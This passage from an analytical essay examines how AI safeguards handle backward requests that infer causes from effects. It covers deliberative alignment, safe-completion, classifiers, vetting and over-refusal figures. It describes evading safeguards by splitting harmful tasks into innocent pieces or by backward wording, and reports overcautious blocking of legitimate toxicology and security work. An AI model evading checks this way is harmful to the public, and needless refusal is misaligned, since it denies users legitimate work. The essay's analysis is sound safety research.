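| Missing physics papers | Journals in a library | Deep knowledge of one field | Evidence that secret work existed |
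| Software patch | The program before and after the change | Programming skill, perhaps less with AI | The location of a flaw, and sometimes a way to exploit it |

Better access to evidence did not lead to more usable results in these cases. The anthrax investigators had far more evidence than anyone else here but learned almost nothing certain about the method, while an outsider with two versions of a program may learn enough to attack other people's computers. How completely the evidence records what happened seems to matter more than access. A patch records a change almost completely, but many different histories could leave the same powder or the same gap in a journal.

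### From remarkable people to language models

Historians remember Flyorov and Morland because their inferences were remarkable, and in Flyorov's case right. Nobody counted the physicists who read too much into a missing paper, or the journalists who worked out a design that would never have worked. The Flyorov and Morland cases therefore show that backward reasoning can reveal closely guarded information, but not how often it does. Estimating how often a model would succeed requires testing models on diagnosis.

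These cases are more useful for showing where a model might help. Warren thought Morland needed to recognise relevant facts, ask good questions and make educated guesses. A model with broad knowledge can do some of this for a user who lacks the background, so an inference that once took unusual persistence might become fairly ordinary. The remaining obstacles in these cases were physical. Morland's readers would still have needed industrial capacity, and reasoning could not have replaced the FBI's collection of samples.

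Without such evidence, a model is poorly equipped to identify who caused a particular event, but it may still be able to explain what generally causes events of that kind. The anthrax review is therefore good evidence that attribution is hard, but much weaker evidence that a model's explanations would be safe.

Human investigators could also choose whom to tell. The FBI gave its scientists unlabelled samples, and software maintainers keep lists of people they trust, but a public chat model usually can't verify who is asking. If the model refuses selectively, its refusals can also reveal information, as the baker's silence did about the butter and the journals' silence did about secret research.

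Software offers the best chance of measuring how often people can work back from outcomes, because companies release patches constantly and researchers don't have to rely on memorable cases. Researchers could take every patch that several companies issued in a given month, wait until customers had installed them, and ask programmers of varying skill to identify the original flaws, with half the programmers using a model. The difference between the two groups' success rates would measure how much the model helps.

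## Evidence from deployed systems and their safeguards

People put backward requests to commercial models every day, so developers have had to choose safeguards without knowing exactly how a question's direction affects refusals. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have relied less on how a request looks. They now also judge the answer and, for the riskiest subjects, check who is asking. Both companies were mainly concerned with dual-use requests in general, but most of these changes also make direction matter less.

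### Reasoning over a written policy

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It shows the model the relevant part of the policy along with each request and records the model's reasoning and reply. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters out bad examples. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the prompts in the remaining examples and trains the model on them, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the policy scores the replies.

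OpenAI reports that its o1 model, which had this training, became both safer on harmful requests and more willing to answer harmless ones.

This should in principle help with backward requests, since a rule in plain language can cover dangerous information however someone asks for it. But a model that faithfully follows a rule with gaps will still answer requests the rule fails to cover. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, a model refused if the request sought or closely resembled "advice or instructions". A question about what caused something doesn't obviously do either. A model carefully following that policy could therefore have refused a forward request but answered its backward counterpart.

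### Scoring the answer

OpenAI's next method, safe-completion, keeps the reasoning about policy but changes what earns a reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with a reason and some alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply then receives the reward

$$r = h \times s$$

where h is how helpful the reply is and s is how well it keeps to the policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h without doing what the user asked, for example by suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

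Suppose that ruining other people's bread were a serious harm, and that someone asked why a loaf had collapsed. With invented scores, four possible replies might compare like this:

| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the cause and gives the timings and temperatures that would repeat it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Names the likely causes and how to tell them apart | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Declines, but suggests asking a baker to examine the loaf | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
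| Declines without comment | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Training would favour the general diagnosis. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a reply with s at 0 earns nothing however helpful it is. But a gain in helpfulness can still outweigh a small loss of safety. A fuller diagnosis with h at 0.9 and s at 0.75 would earn about 0.68, slightly more than the safer one.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to focus on whether a reply provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Yuan and colleagues list several kinds of help that can count, including step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting. Troubleshooting involves reasoning backward from a failure to its cause, so the policy explicitly covers one important kind of backward request. Their scheme for classifying requests also treats a historical question as dual-use if describing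 the past event would give instructions that someone could follow today.

The wording of the request still matters somewhat. Both graders see the request as well as the reply, and the model should refuse a user who states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information is general enough to give anyone else.

Safe-completion works best when the danger increases with the level of detail. It often does, but in the hydrogen bomb case the disputed secret was a set of concepts, and a high-level explanation might have revealed them. A short, general explanation with no procedure can still supply the one causal link that the asker lacked. Whether the graders would catch this depends on how well they understand the subject.

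### Comparing safe-completion with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. For the controlled pair, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other pair was two released models, o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. They had every model answer each of about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users four times.

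Another model graded the answers as safe or unsafe. It also sorted the requests into benign, dual-use and malicious, using only the text of the request. Human reviewers then compared, without seeing OpenAI's policy, answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour.

| Measure | Controlled pair | o3 and GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use requests | Better with safe-completion | 9 points higher for GPT-5 |
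| Safety on malicious requests | About the same overall | 10 points higher for GPT-5 |
| Answers that people rated safe | 87% with refusal training, 90% with safe-completion | 85% for o3, 90% for GPT-5 |
| Answers that people found more helpful | 30% with refusal training, 53% with safe-completion | 32% for o3, 56% for GPT-5 |

The 9-point gain is large but hard to attribute to safe-completion, since GPT-5 also differs from o3 in architecture, training data and general ability. The controlled pair better isolates the effect of safe-completion, and its results are more modest. The human ratings are valuable because the automated safety grader applied much the same policy that training had rewarded, which could have inflated the new method's scores.

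Some of the reported gain in helpfulness comes from how the scale scores refusals. On malicious requests, safe-completion raised the average helpfulness of safe answers in the controlled pair by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 by definition, and safety advice that doesn't help with the task scores 2, so much of the increase could come from refusals that now include such advice.

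In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model on one kind of request, malicious ones about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor, which is plausible because a model that tries to offer something useful has more chances to reveal slightly too much than one that declines. But the regression still matters, because illicit activity includes weapons and cybercrime and made up 67% of the test requests.

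The new models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On a separate set of 620 requests related to biological risk, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so the number of moderately or highly harmful answers fell by more than these percentages suggest. In the controlled pair, the two models were about equally safe on these requests, and safe-completion raised helpfulness by roughly half a point.

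None of this evidence directly tests whether the direction of inference matters. Yuan and colleagues sorted requests by apparent intent and by subject, so the gain on dual-use requests could have come mostly from forward ones. OpenAI could get much closer to an answer by sorting the same 9,000 requests by direction and comparing the models again.

### Classifiers that watch the exchange

Developers also run separate programs alongside the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for restricted biology work or when the model starts to produce something harmful. If a classifier fires, Opus 5 answers the user instead. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback and considers Opus 5 less able to help a malicious user.

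A classifier that reads the answer is well placed to handle requests that work backward from an effect to its cause, because a dangerous cause may appear only in the answer. A classifier that blocks a whole subject is even less sensitive to the direction of the request. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a question about what made a patient ill and a question about how to make someone ill would both have gone to Opus 5. Such a rule covers both questions equally, but only because it restricts doctors as much as poisoners. It also makes a classifier the more likely cause of the blank replies that Okonkwo and colleagues got when they gave Fable 5 lists of symptoms.

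Even an accurate classifier will mostly stop honest people if dangerous users are rare. Suppose one biology question in 10,000 comes from someone dangerous, and a classifier blocks all of those and 1% of the rest. It blocks about 100 questions from honest users for every dangerous one. Anthropic deliberately adds to this number by blocking some requests that are very likely benign, in case the classifier misjudges those near the boundary.

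In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define restricted content, describing benign uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks from Fable to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results should now usually reach Fable, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

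How much protection a fallback gives depends on how much less capable the weaker model is. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as less capable in biology than Fable 5, but its announcement gives no figures, so it is unclear how much less a malicious user would learn if a troubleshooting question were rerouted to Opus 5.

### Why a stated purpose settles little

Considering why a user wants information is less crude than blocking by subject, but it works badly in computer security because a dishonest user can state whatever purpose gets the request accepted. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, describes two requests for identical actions that differed only in their stated purpose. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

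Irregular proposes ignoring the stated purpose and rating the technical content of a request as low, moderate or high on five questions:

- How much of an attack would a full answer carry out?
- How much harm could follow if the user were hostile?
- How much expertise would the answer supply?
- How much would it improve the user's defences?
- How often do legitimate users ask for this kind of thing?

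A developer can then choose how to combine the ratings. A very strict policy would allow only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, but Irregular warns that this would probably block a lot of useful defensive work.

The list doesn't include the direction of reasoning, but direction would often affect the ratings. Working out from a company's logs how an intruder got in helps the defender a great deal and carries out no part of an attack. Explaining how a piece of captured malware works would also help a defender, but might rate higher for risk and expertise. The scheme would therefore allow many security requests that call for backward reasoning, because of what the answers contain, but would still catch some.

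Experts currently assign the ratings by hand, judging each request on its own. Judging requests separately is a serious limitation because an attacker can split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. Irregular cites the GTG-1002 hacking campaign as a case where this kind of failure contributed to real harm.

Irregular's argument applies much better to claims of a good purpose than to admissions of a harmful one. Everyone has a reason to claim a good purpose, so the claim is weak evidence, but someone who admits wanting to hurt people has very little to gain by saying so. OpenAI's rule of refusing users who state a harmful aim is therefore consistent with giving little weight to claims of a good one. Backward requests complicate this because they suggest a good purpose without stating it. A person who asks what caused an accident sounds like an investigator, so a model may be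 more willing to answer even though the person never claimed to be one.

### Checking who is asking

Companies can verify who their users are instead of guessing each user's purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model that relies mainly on this approach. OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Only approved organisations can use the model. OpenAI checks that each applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model and the ability to control access to it. OpenAI can later narrow or revoke an organisation's access.

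Anthropic sells one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in biology and security so that anyone can use it, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone | Vetted organisations in security and the life sciences | Approved organisations in the life sciences |
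| Advanced biology research | Mostly goes to Opus 5 | Looser safeguards for approved users | Answers, except to malicious requests |
| Main protection | Classifiers | Vetting, looser classifiers and monitoring | Vetting and monitoring, with no automatic blocking in real time |

For backward requests, this is the most complete way to make wording irrelevant. An approved toxicologist can ask what poisoned a patient, or how a poison works, without having to find wording a classifier will accept.

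OpenAI treats backward reasoning in biology as a sensitive ability. Of the six tests it used to judge whether GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could contribute to severe biological harm, four involve troubleshooting. For one of them, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed results. The model had to work out what had gone wrong. OpenAI also sells the model partly on this skill. On another test, which involves linking changes in a laboratory procedure to their outcomes, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5.

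Verification can approve a qualified person who has bad intentions. The Justice Department concluded that a scientist at an army research institute sent the anthrax letters, though no court tested that conclusion. Someone in that position would probably have passed any credential check. Both companies therefore keep monitoring users after granting access. OpenAI looks for activity that doesn't fit the customer's approved purpose, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that users must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

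The risk of wrongly approving a user depends partly on how much that user would gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to prepare research reports on difficult biological problems. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This suggests that the model saves experts a lot of time on reading and analysis, but that the resulting plans would be hard to carry out.

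### The cost to people who work backward for a living

Toxicologists are the most clearly disadvantaged of Fable's ordinary users. Much of their work is inferring causes from effects, and Anthropic names toxicology as a subject that it sends to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed in August 2026 that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use Opus models for now. None of these announcements mentions forensic scientists. Forensic toxicologists presumably have the same problem, but the effect on other forensic scientists is unknown.

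Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the company's generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". Security teams can apply for one of three levels of fuller access. It is reasonable to ask a large security company to apply, but a small firm that discovers a break-in on a Friday night may need to know how the intruder got in before anyone could process its application. The firm would still get some help, because Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model instead of refusing them outright.

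A diagnosis from the best available model can be very valuable. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model found the cause of a rare crash in an investment firm's software that the firm's engineers had been unable to explain for several years. Anthropic chose to publish this anecdote, but it is still a good example of what a backward request can achieve when no safeguard blocks it.

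Blocks have become much less common. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with a fall of about 60% in security and 40% in biology. Combined with Anthropic's earlier figures, this gives a rough idea of what would have happened to every 1,000 requests that the original safeguards blocked:

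| Model | Biology requests still blocked | Security requests still blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, original safeguards | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fable 5.1 | 150 | 400 |
| Fable 5.2 | 90 | 160 |

The table is only a rough comparison, because the figures come from different products and Anthropic hasn't described them consistently. It first described the 85% drop in biology as a drop in all fallbacks, then as a drop in fallbacks on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. The security figure for Fable 5.1 includes both mistakes that Anthropic corrected and requests to find software flaws, which it decided to allow.

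These numbers also don't give the rate of over-refusal. To calculate it, Anthropic would have to publish how many legitimate requests users made and how many of those it blocked. A 55% fall could leave one legitimate request in ten blocked, or one in ten thousand. User reports confirm that over-refusal happened, but not how often. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes benign requests that set off the safeguards, sometimes stopping a session mid-task.

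Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, differences between their scores give another estimate of how much the safeguards hinder legitimate work. On a test of computer-based scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The gap was wider on a coding test of the previous versions, where Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%. The safeguards evidently hinder most scientists and programmers fairly little. But these scores are averages over many kinds of task, so they are almost no help in estimating the effect on a toxicologist, who works entirely on a restricted subject.

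Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, even though they block fewer requests. It had two outside organisations test Fable 5.1's security safeguards and a third run automated tests, and found no evidence of a critical way around them. It hasn't reported whether the testers tried backward requests. Some trade-off between safety and usefulness is probably unavoidable, as Glukhov and colleagues proved for their own standard, but the original safeguards seem to have been so broad that Anthropic could remove many blocks with little loss of safety.

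### Public reports of misuse

There appears to be no well-known public case of someone misusing a deployed model through backward requests. The closest recent reports concern biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases.

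Those cases matter here mainly because the users were scientists, whom verification is meant to admit and whose questions would be hard to tell from ordinary research. Their work could have supported a weapons programme, but that doesn't show which direction their questions took, or that the answers gave them anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that backward requests are harmless. Companies tend to describe misuse by who was responsible and what they were working on, so a published case could involve a backward request without mentioning it. A successful one would also be unusually hard to notice, since a malicious user who asks why an experiment failed and gets a useful answer looks just like a legitimate user.
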